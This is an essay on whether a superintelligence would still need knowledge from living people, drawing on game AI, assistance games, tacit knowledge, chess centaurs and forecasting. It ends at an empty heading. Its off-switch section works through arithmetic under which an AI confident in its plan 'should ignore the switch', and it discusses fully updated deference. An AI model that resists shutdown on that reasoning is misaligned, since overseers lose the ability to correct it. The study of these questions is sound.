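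Their test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and usually need one another's support to advance. In the version they used, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. The researchers first trained an imitator on human games. Their program, Diplodocus, then learned by self-play, but with a penalty for straying from the imitator. In planning, each simulated player picks its move probabilities *π* to maximise

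*u*(*π*) − *λ* · *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*)

where *u* is the expected score, *τ* is the imitator's move probabilities, and *D* measures how far *π* is from *τ*. If the other players' moves are held fixed, the best choice gives each move *a* a probability proportional to *τ*(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/*λ*), where *Q*(*a*) is the move's expected score. Suppose people make one move nine times in ten and another once in ten, and the rare move would raise the expected score by 0.1. With *λ* at 0.1, the player would make the rare move 23% of the time. With *λ* at 0.01, it would make it almost always. Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values of *λ*, some of them high, while it uses a low one itself. It therefore expects human habits from others without being bound by them.

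In a 200-game tournament, 62 people played against four programs, with one program and six people in each game. Seven equally good players would each average about 14% of the score.

| Program | What it took from human games | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for straying from human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Same, with a weaker penalty for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
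| BRBot | Trained against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Nothing | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are about four points, so the result doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or than BRBot. DORA also used a different planning method, so the lack of human games may not explain its whole deficit. But DORA had beaten people at a two-player version of Diplomacy, which has no allies, and it did poorly once it needed allies. Starting from human games wasn't enough either. A related program did this and then trained freely, and its play drifted away from human habits. In tests among AI programs it scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

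More recent work makes the recorded games look less necessary. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes an Overcooked program that learned with a varied population of self-play agents, including half-trained ones. It scored higher with human partners than a program trained on a human imitator. Carroll and colleagues had suspected that practice in many different kitchens might also make up for the lack of human data. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a program that played only with itself, in kitchens drawn from an enormous number of computer-generated layouts. When 80 people played two of the original kitchens, which the program had never seen, it outscored a version of Strouse's method that had trained in them. Another method, also trained in those kitchens, scored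 higher than Jha and colleagues' program, but people found their program more adaptable and less frustrating.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained a program with varied partners in varied kitchens, again without human games. It scored highest of six programs tested with 73 human partners. They also used a simpler task, where two players must meet at one of two goals, and found that varied surroundings don't stop a program that practises only with itself from forming private habits. With an unfamiliar partner in an unfamiliar layout, such a program scored about half as much as theirs.

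These game-playing programs don't need recordings of people, but they still have to learn from the person they are playing with. They have learned to pick up a partner's habits during the game. A superintelligence would presumably be far better at this and might learn how someone moves around a kitchen after watching for only a few seconds. It couldn't learn English from watching someone so briefly, but it could learn it from records.

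The card game Hanabi is a harder test, because its conventions carry more information. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and give limited hints about which to play. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports that programs trained by self-play average up to 24.61 points out of 25 with copies of themselves but do badly with unfamiliar partners. One pair of programs learned to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess.

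In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) looked for conventions in a cooperative card game by comparing how often each play failed with how often it would fail if hints meant only what they literally say. People sometimes played a card that no hint had mentioned, immediately after their partner had named the colour of a different card. This play would fail 69.6% of the time if the hints were taken literally, but it failed only 5.7% of the time. The players belong to an online community that teaches a trick called the finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another. None of the AI programs in the comparison, all trained without human games, had learned to use the finesse, but the best one still averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in the human games.

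A program can play Hanabi better than most people without knowing the convention called the finesse, but it won't understand a partner who uses it. Players publish their conventions, so an AI could learn the finesse by reading. Only living people could teach it conventions too recent or too local to have been written down. People will keep making new ones, but each is usually quick to learn.

### Preferences

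A person's own wishes look like a better candidate, since she is the obvious authority on them. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed what researchers now call assistance games. The AI and the person receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The AI assigns probabilities to goals she might have and revises them as it watches her act or hears her instructions. A year later, the researchers used this set-up to ask whether an AI would let someone switch it off.

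Suppose a gardening AI is about to replace a woman's roses with vegetables. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would like this, which would be worth 10 units to her, and a 40% chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it tells her the plan and she can switch it off, she will stop the plan only if she would hate it, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 units. Letting her decide is worth 4 units more than going ahead, so the AI has a reason not to disable the switch.

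If she makes the wrong decision a fraction *q* of the time, waiting for her is worth 6 − 10*q*, which is still better than going ahead as long as *q* is below 40%. More generally, if the AI is more than 50% confident in its plan, waiting is better only when her error rate is lower than the AI's estimated chance of being wrong. Once the AI is 99% sure that she wants vegetables, going ahead is worth 9.8 units. If she errs 5% of the time, waiting is worth 9.4, so the AI should ignore the switch.

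An AI that defers to people because it expects to learn from them will stop deferring when it has learned all it can. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The AI would then pursue its best estimate of what people want, and being switched off would interfere with that. It might not defer even while learning, if it could learn more by studying people while staying in control. The danger is greatest if the goals it considered at the start didn't include the true one, because more evidence would then make it confident in whichever wrong goal fits best. In 2018 Ryan Carey published small examples in which a programmer's mistake of this kind removes the AI's reason to obey a shutdown command.

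Defenders of assistance games can reply that an AI that really knows what the woman wants does her no harm by ignoring the switch, so the problem is an AI that wrongly believes it knows. A careful design would never rule out any goal entirely and would allow for errors in its own assumptions. They can also point out that people change their minds, and that the woman may not know whether she prefers vegetables until she has spent a summer growing them.

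People change their minds, which is a good reason to think that an AI will always have more to learn about their preferences. It is a weaker reason to think that the AI will let people switch it off. By the same arithmetic, the AI should keep waiting for a person's decision only if it is more likely to be wrong about her wishes, perhaps because they have changed, than she is to press the wrong button. A superintelligence could probably predict many of the changes. Yudkowsky's objection seems correct about the incentive, even if an AI with accurate beliefs would do no damage by following it.

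Observing people may never be enough to find out what they want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences, even if an AI observes all of it. A father who loses a chess game to his daughter may want to win and be bad at chess, or he may want her to win and be skilled at losing on purpose. Any behaviour fits a person who always does what best serves his goals, and it also fits a person who has the opposite goals and gets every decision wrong. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because these absurd ones are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.

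Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, put the result as

*H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(*π*)

Here *R* is what a person wants, *p* is how well or badly she turns wants into choices, *π* is the resulting behaviour, and *H* is the amount of information needed to specify each. Behaviour contains less information than the wants and the way of choosing together, so an AI needs extra assumptions to infer them from behaviour. One example from the paper is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. People rarely state such assumptions because they seem too obvious.

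Asking her doesn't avoid the difficulty, because her answer is also behaviour, and she may only be being polite. A brain scan would provide more evidence, but the AI would still need assumptions about which brain activity counts as wanting and which as a mistake. Those assumptions would presumably come from people, either from the AI's designers or from the large body of human writing that takes them for granted. The AI would need to learn them only once, but it would still need evidence about a particular woman to apply them to her.

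An AI that knew *π* completely could predict everything the woman would do, including which vegetables she would complain about. It would need to separate her wants from her mistakes only if it were trying to give her what she wants.

On some questions, people may have no preference for an AI to learn. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* presents imagined memoirs about humans who serve ants. In one, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that the ants would like some ants to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they can see other colonies develop faster. The Council stopped asking the ants long ago, because no ant can understand the question. Conitzer thinks people could be in the same position if a superintelligence had options no human could have imagined. Even if people are the only authority on what they want, they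 might then have no answer to give about the decisions it found hardest.

### Tacit and local knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up a third kind of knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". His favourite example was cycling. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into a curve on the side they're falling towards. For a given tilt, the curvature needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going half as fast needs a curve four times as tight. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and knowing it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

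Polanyi's example is less convincing as a reason to consult cyclists. He could write the rule down because it follows from physics, and engineers have built robots that balance on bicycles. A camera can also record how a cyclist rides, even though she can't state what she knows.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found a case closer to what an AI might need when he studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from published papers alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had a working laser. The length of one wire mattered, and a builder could copy it from a working laser and succeed without realising it was important. A superintelligence that had only the papers might have been stuck too, though it could have calculated the wire's effect or tried different lengths. It could also have learned the length by looking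 at a working laser, without anyone's help.

Collins later pointed out that riding a bicycle in traffic requires more than balance. The rider has to know how local drivers behave at a junction and what a nod from one of them means. This knowledge is tacit too, but it depends on what other people do, so an AI could not learn it by studying bicycles and would have to observe the traffic.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that an economy depends heavily on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers would otherwise sail half empty. People could state such facts if asked in time, but no central planner could gather them all, because they are scattered among millions of people and soon out of date. Prices let people respond to these facts without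 anyone having to gather them. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing why.

Some of the knowledge in Hayek's examples no longer has to come from a person. Large ships now broadcast their position by radio, and an AI with access to cargo bookings could find the half-empty ones. A microphone could pick up the new rattle that a ship's engineer notices in a pump. An AI can also read prices, though they exist only while someone is trading.

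But a superintelligence would have to install those microphones, and the engineer is already on board. For some time, asking her might use fewer resources than replacing her with sensors, especially in places where there are still few machines. This advantage would shrink as machines took over more of the world's work, because the AIs running the ships would have the local knowledge.

Hayek made a better argument for needing living people in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, where he said that competition brings out facts that nobody would otherwise know. A baker can't look up what to charge for a new kind of loaf, because her customers haven't yet decided what they would give up for it. A sensor in the shop can record their decisions, but only once there are customers who have made them. With sensors in place, the knowledge that only people can supply is again mostly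 about their preferences.

### Experience

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. Jackson thought it obvious that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

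A superintelligence that had never felt pain or tasted coffee could be in Mary's position. It might know everything about the nerves and chemistry involved and still not know what either is like for a person.

Philosophers have several replies to Jackson:

- Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining red and recognising it by sight, and doesn't learn a new fact.
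- Earl Conee argued that she becomes acquainted with red, as one might meet a man after reading his biography.
- Brian Loar and others argued that she meets a fact she already knew under a new concept, like someone who knows all about the evening star and learns to pick out the same planet in the morning.
- Daniel Dennett denied that she would be surprised at all. If she really knew everything physical, he thought, she could tell at once if someone tried to trick her with a blue banana.

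Jackson later gave up the argument. Most of these replies allow that Mary lacked something while she was in the room, but they differ over whether it was a fact. If Lewis is right, a superintelligence would lack no information about colour, only the ability to imagine it.

In Jackson's story, Mary learns what red is like by seeing it. Her colleagues outside the room had seen red all their lives, but they couldn't have taught her what it was like by talking about it, even for years. If words can't convey an experience, a living person can't teach it to an AI any better than a book can. The AI would have to have the experience itself, and if it could build itself a suitable mind, it might not need a human for that. If words can convey the experience, the AI may be able to learn it from the great deal people have already written about things like coffee and pain.

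People can still report what they are feeling. For example, a patient taking a new medication can tell her doctor whether she is dizzy. But this is ordinary information about her current state, and the doctor can learn it without feeling dizzy too.

Morris (2025) goes further in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, a paper on AI and human coexistence. She writes that AI systems cannot verify that people are conscious, and that this could justify harming us. She contrasts humans, who must consume other living things for energy, with an AI that isn't bound by biology and so, she thinks, need not inherit our competitiveness. She argues that people will have to negotiate with such an AI because they won't be able to control it.

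People can't verify one another's consciousness directly either, so they infer it from what others say and do and from how similar their bodies are. A superintelligence could make a similar inference, though with less similarity to rely on. Morris also holds that conscious experience is unnecessary for explaining the human and AI behaviour that matters to safety. If she is right, an AI could predict what people will do without settling whether they feel anything. Jackson's original argument has a similar consequence, because he thought experiences had no physical effects. On his view, Mary could have predicted every word anyone ever said about tomatoes from inside her room. The knowledge she lacked would not have been useful for any decision that depended only on what people do, though it would matter to someone who cared how they felt.

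### What this knowledge is worth to different minds

Most of what people alone can supply is therefore knowledge about people. The chief exceptions are facts such as the rattle in the pump, which would be useful to any mind that needed to move cargo, but these are also the facts that sensors could most easily supply instead. A superintelligence building telescopes on the far side of the Moon would have little use for the finesse in Hanabi or a woman's views on roses. One that wanted to help people would need to know what they want and how they feel, while one that only had to deal with them would want to know how they behave. The value of knowing how to deal with people is also a weak reason to expect a superintelligence to keep them alive, since it would have little use for that knowledge if they were gone.

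An AI may seek knowledge about people without aiming to help them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one video a day for each user and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Some features of a video matched what users enjoyed, and others, such as cliffhangers, exploited their weaknesses. A system that started with no knowledge of its users succeeded less than 40% of the time, and it improved as it learned from what they watched. One that knew both their tastes and their weaknesses from the start succeeded about 77% of the time, but its users would have been better off doing something else. A system that always chose the video the user would most enjoy left its users better off, but they finished the video only 46% of the time.

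## Whether human input still helps systems that outperform people

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outplay them. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in a match in León, Spain, where both players could consult a computer. Later tournaments let people enter in teams and use as many chess programs, or engines, as they liked. Players called a team of people and engines a centaur, after the mythical creature that is half human and half horse.

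### Why centaurs stopped winning

There were eight of these "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, when the best engines were already stronger than any person. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) says that a centaur consistently came first. That may be a slight overstatement, because the winning entry in the second tournament relied on Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, and its human partners may have added little. But in the first tournament, two amateurs who knew their software well, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, finished ahead of grandmasters who also had engines.

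In centaur chess teams, which pair people with chess engines, the people mostly decided which engine to follow when the engines recommended different moves, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). They didn't usually contribute better moves of their own.

How much human input helped engines in freestyle chess depends on the measure. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a stronger engine from 2013 to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. The freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 highest rates of agreement with the 2013 engine. They did slightly worse than the engines playing alone on average error per move, mostly because those engines made very small errors in long matches run by an engine-testing group.

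In 2017 a chess engine playing alone won a large freestyle tournament, and the best centaur, a human working with engines, came third. Engines had become so strong that a person gained nothing by choosing between them. The choice began to matter again when engines that worked on quite different principles appeared, but according to Marginal Revolution, a program was by then making that choice instead of a person.

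Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated what happens to a chess team as one partner becomes stronger than the other. They paired Maia, a program that imitates human players and plays like a strong amateur, with Leela, which learned entirely by playing itself. When they suggested different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against another engine, scoring 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

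When the partners were about equally strong, Maia averaged 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a very strong engine as manager, choosing between their suggested moves, the team averaged about 0.50, although the same engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves. It evaluated each suggestion as if it would play the rest of the game itself, and the weaker partners often couldn't follow up. A manager that had learned from results alone which partner to rely on in which positions did better, at 0.54. An "oracle" that played out both suggestions against a copy of the opponent before choosing scored 0.80.

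They then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions and kept Maia the same. Both managers could still make the team better than Leela alone at the first step, but neither could at the next two. The oracle improved on Leela every time, though it rarely followed Maia. So Maia could still help in a few important positions, but the managers couldn't tell which. As in the example of the AI that was right 90% of the time, a weaker partner's answers help most when the stronger system knows when to trust them.

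However, the oracle knew exactly how the opponent would reply, so it could have benefited from almost any second suggestion, including one from another engine. The experiment shows that a much weaker partner can be useful in principle, but not that the partner has to play like a person.

### What correspondence chess shows now

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and their international federation allows them to use engines, so every game is between two human-engine teams. The American correspondence league CCLA has published the results of the first 32 world championship finals, and the federation has reported the result of the 33rd.

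| World championship final | Years | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–84 | 43% |
| 20th | 2004–11 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–13 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 93% |

Even the last two rows overstate how often anyone outplayed an opponent. In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of his 16 games, apparently by forfeiting most of them. The Spectator set those games aside, along with a win that came from an error in entering a move, and found one ordinary win among the other 120. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records that all ten wins in the 33rd final resulted from the sudden death of a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, and that the ten players who benefited shared the title. By 23 August 2026 the players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games, and the next *Report of the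 Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) records them all as draws.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), Jon Edwards, the winner of the 32nd final, recalls beating strong opponents by out-researching them. In one game he reached a position from a 2014 opening book in which the engines of the time preferred a move that led to a drawn ending. He found a winning move that the engines had missed because its advantage appeared only far beyond the depth they searched. Edwards thinks that engines with neural networks have since removed most such chances. He thinks people's main remaining hope is slow manoeuvring in blocked positions. He tried this in the final, but his plan needed more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty.

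*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws now make up around 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments. Organisers have begun testing a scoring system that gives more points to the player with more material when a game is drawn.

These draws show that one player's judgement hardly ever adds enough to beat another player with similar software. They don't directly compare centaurs with engines, since every player is a human using an engine. A draw is also probably the result of perfect play by both sides. If so, a superintelligence that entered the world final would draw nearly all its games too. People stopped making a difference in correspondence chess partly because hardly any room for improvement was left, and there is no reason to think medicine or engineering is close to such a limit. A strong record also doesn't prove that a program has no gaps, since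 amateurs beat superhuman Go programs with the ring trick.

### When the person makes the final decision

Chess might be unusual, so experiments on other tasks are useful too. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023 and yielded 370 effect sizes, which are differences in performance measured in standard deviations so that researchers can compare tasks with different scoring.

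On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which of them was better. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. The losses came mostly from tasks that involved making a decision. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, showed a small average gain, but there were few such experiments and the gain could have been due to chance.

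The meta-analysis is not strong evidence that a superior AI has nothing to learn from people, because it mainly measures how well people use advice from an AI. In a typical experiment, the AI advised and the person decided, so the person could overrule the AI when the AI was right. A superintelligence that consulted people would presumably make its own decision, and by Good's theorem, an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by hearing free advice. The AI systems in the meta-analysis are also several generations old.

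A more recent draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026), compared predictions by newer AI models with predictions by people who had the same information. The predictions were about 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The projects had started after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. The models compared each pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers also asked 346 managers and three trained investors for predictions.

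The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, put about 79% of pairs in the right order, while the best human forecaster got roughly 60% right. Neither a crowd of forecasters nor a combination of people and AI did better than that model. The sample is small, and the researchers could identify the best model only after they knew the results. Someone choosing beforehand might have picked a worse model, and human forecasts might have improved on it. The people and models also all saw the same descriptions, which left out anything a person might have learned by visiting the company or talking to its customers.

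### What a weaker forecaster can add

Forecasting gives a cleaner test, because the outcome eventually shows who was right and anyone can average two forecasts without letting either forecaster overrule the other. Suppose an AI and a person both estimate some quantity. Let *a* be the typical size of the AI's error, *h* the typical size of the person's, and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If neither tends to be too high or too low, the weighted average with the smallest error gives the person's estimate a weight of

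*w* = (*a*² − *r* · *a* · *h*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2 · *r* · *a* · *h*)

If the person's errors are twice as large as the AI's and unrelated to them, the person should get a weight of 20%, and the average will have an error about 11% smaller than the AI's. If the person's errors are ten times as large, the right weight is about 1% and the improvement is only half a percent. The person gets a positive weight only if *r* is less than *a*/*h*. A person whose errors are twice as large therefore adds nothing when the correlation is 0.5. (Above that, the formula gives a negative weight, so the AI should move slightly away from the person's estimate, but this helps only if it knows the correlation very accurately.)

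As an AI improves, *a*/*h* falls, and people have to be more independent of it to help. People who ask an AI before they answer are likely to become less independent.

Other AIs can also provide independent judgment. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one that repeats what the others say. It also reports an experiment in which discussion improved the forecasts of groups of different AI models, but not of groups of copies of one model. This result gives some support to the worry that copies share blind spots.

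### Human forecasts and the best AI forecasts

In late 2025, adding human forecasts still made an AI system's forecasts more accurate. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) searches the news, makes several forecasts of the same event and reconciles them. On questions from busy prediction markets, where people bet on future events, it was less accurate than the market price, but an average of the two was more accurate than either. Some traders use AI, so the price isn't purely human, but it contained something useful that the system had missed.

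A less expert crowd may already have little to add. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises eleven analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, which compares AI programs with its ordinary users and with a paid team of its best forecasters. It concludes that the ordinary users' combined forecast is starting to give the best programs little useful information. In one analysis, researchers tuned an AI's instructions to bring its forecasts closer to that combined forecast. On new questions, the AI averaged 2.76 points per question with the tuned instructions, compared with 4.71 with the original ones. This is weak evidence because the result has other possible explanations, including that the forecasts used for tuning may have been out of date.

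Professional forecasters were much harder to match, and AI programs can probably still learn from them. The professionals beat a team of the best programs in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and they were still ahead of individual programs on Metaculus's rankings in May 2026.

Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. One system, made by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

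Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. But the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the gap becomes less reliable over time.

A second, more important objection is that ForecastBench gives the AI systems the current market price on its market questions. *The copier line* compared forecasts on these questions with the prices. In 442 cases the forecaster did worse than the price it had received, and none of the 527 tests showed a reliable improvement on the price. An AI that copied the price would have done better than most of its rivals. So the AI systems that rivalled the superforecasters had help from many human bettors on these questions, and it's hard to know how they would have done without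 it.

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal live forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included whether a state would restrict data centres and what Brent crude oil would cost. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

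The people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the best forecasters, and its questions cover only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The forecaster used to think that AI systems would be at a disadvantage because they lack the sense people get from experience of how things tend to go. He now thinks this sense matters less, because people often rely on it when they don't have time to do research. An AI can do that research. For one question, an AI program read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's election board.

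People may still be better than AI at forecasting the distant future, though capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to check. People may also be better at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these about a year ago, and that experts think they are still worse than the top superforecasters.

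None of these contests measured how much the best AI of 2026 would gain from the best human forecasters. A test would have to average the AI's forecasts with the humans' on the same new questions, without giving the AI a market price first. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which would supply the human forecasts for such a test.

AI forecasters depend on people as sources even when they don't need them as judges. One company, Preseen, is trying to score news pundits' past accuracy so that its AI can select which ones to use. People also supply basic facts, such as the vote count in Ethiopia, that an AI can read only after someone has produced them.

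### Human help with research

Research has no final score showing how much the human and the AI each contributed, so claims about their contributions are harder to check. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its AI model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years, and that the group said it had shared its unpublished findings with Claude.

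If the group is right, Claude learned something directly from the scientists that it could not have found in published work, because they had not yet published their observations. Their advantage was temporary, since an AI with its own laboratory might have made the same observations, and any AI could have read about them after publication. Help of this kind can save an AI years, even if people are not the only possible source of it. The dispute also shows how easily an account of an AI's discovery can leave out what people contributed.

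OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", an AI system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research that would take a skilled person a few days. As a rough measure of how often its research agents need help, OpenAI reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security.

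An intervention might correct a mistake or explain what the researcher wanted. Corrections should become rarer as the agents improve. Agents could need clarification for much longer, because more capable agents can take on vaguer requests. The figure also covers only tasks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how often tasks failed despite human help.

Both camps would expect today's research agents to need help, since the agents are not yet better than their supervisors at everything those supervisors do. The claim that a superintelligence would need nobody is about systems that do surpass their supervisors in this way. In chess, human help did become useless once machines got far enough ahead, but chess is a small, closed domain with fixed rules.

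### What laboratories buy from experts

AI companies also pay people directly for what they know. In October 2025, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than a hundred former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions for its AI and build financial models of deals such as stock market listings. A month earlier, The Information had reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments, where an AI is given tasks in imitations of the software people use at work.

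These purchases are good evidence that human knowledge was still valuable to the AI systems of the time. Companies that had already trained on vast amounts of public writing wouldn't have paid bankers if that writing contained everything a banker knows. Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, such as which assumptions a client will question, and no one can record it until the banker does the work.

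However, a banker needs to record each example only once. Every copy of the AI can learn from the banker's model of a stock market listing, so the company needs a different or harder example next time. The price shows what that next example is worth to a company whose AI still makes mistakes that bankers notice, but it provides little evidence of what an AI would pay once bankers could no longer find any mistakes.

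Training environments may keep the experts useful for longer, because judging work is often easier than producing it. A banker could recognise a better financial model than she could have built, and the AI could learn from her scores. This stops working when the AI's work becomes too good or too complicated for her to judge. She might still know whether her clients would want the deal, but the AI could also ask them.

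## Whether records or simulations could replace living people as a source

An AI wouldn't have to ask a banker's clients what they wanted if it could work out the answer from records, or from a simulation of the clients. In *AI Needs Us?*, an essay on LessWrong, Tom Dekan argues that neither could fully replace living people. He assumes that a superintelligence would want to learn as much as possible, and concludes that it would keep us around to do so. He starts from the saying that the map is not the territory. Here people are the territory, and the AI's model of them is the map. The argument then goes like this:

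1. A person may have no complete description shorter than the person, so any smaller model leaves something out.
2. There may be no way to find out what people will do except to follow every step.
3. Small differences grow, so a model that starts slightly wrong soon goes badly wrong.
4. An AI that wants to know about people must therefore watch real ones.

Dekan supports these steps with well-established ideas from mathematics and physics, but the ideas prove less about people than he needs.

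### How short a description can be

The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the data and then stops. In symbols,

*K*(*x*) = min { |*p*| : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

where *x* is the data, *p* is a program, |*p*| is its length and *U* is the computer that runs it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a tiny complexity, because one line of code prints them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because there aren't enough short programs to go round. Fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program at least ten digits shorter than itself.

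Dekan suggests that the shortest program for a human life might be as long as the life. Nobody could prove this about a particular person, because a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that any given system of axioms can't prove that a particular sequence needs a program longer than some limit. Finzi and colleagues note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand binary digits. The suggestion is still plausible if the description has to include every atom, since the jostling of atoms is close to random. A description of only what someone said and did would be far shorter. If a person's words and deliberate actions carry about 10 binary digits a second, eighty years of waking life come to about two gigabytes.

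A life that can't be described briefly could still be described at length, just as someone can write down a million coin tosses even if there is no way to shorten the list. Kolmogorov complexity limits how far an AI could compress its records of a person, but it doesn't show that the AI would need the person as well as the records.

Complex data can also contain little to learn. Shuffling the pixels in a photograph of a cat makes the picture harder to compress, but it also makes the cat unrecognizable. Finzi and colleagues use shuffled animal pictures as an example of data that is full of information in the ordinary technical sense but from which a learner can learn almost nothing.

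### Behaviour without a shortcut

An astronomer can use a formula to find where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years, without tracing every orbit. Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* that many processes have no such formula. He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is, in effect, to trace each step.

Rows of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule are a small example. If each cell copies its left-hand neighbour, the whole pattern moves one place to the right at every step, so after a million steps it will be a million places to the right. Under another rule, called rule 30, a cell is on at the next step when exactly one of two things is true: its left-hand neighbour was on, or at least one of the cell itself and its right-hand neighbour was on. If a single cell is on at the start, the next three rows are 111, 11001 and 1101111.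 Nobody has found a quick way to jump to the millionth row. Finzi and colleagues tested language models on several such rules, including rule 30, and the models made no progress on it.

Wolfram points out that rule 30 has a very short description, even though its later steps have to be calculated. A list of old coin tosses has a long description, but looking up the thousandth toss takes no calculation. Dekan moves between compressibility and predictability as if they were the same, but human life could be hard to compress and easy to predict, or the reverse.

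Irreducibility also limits how few steps are needed, not how quickly they can be run. A computer can work out the rows of rule 30 much faster than a person with squared paper. If human behaviour is irreducible, an AI couldn't use a formula to skip steps, but it could still simulate every one. Nobody knows whether a computer could simulate a whole person faster than the person lives. If it could, Dekan's second step would be as good a reason to build the simulation as to watch the person.

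### Snooker and the referee's gravity

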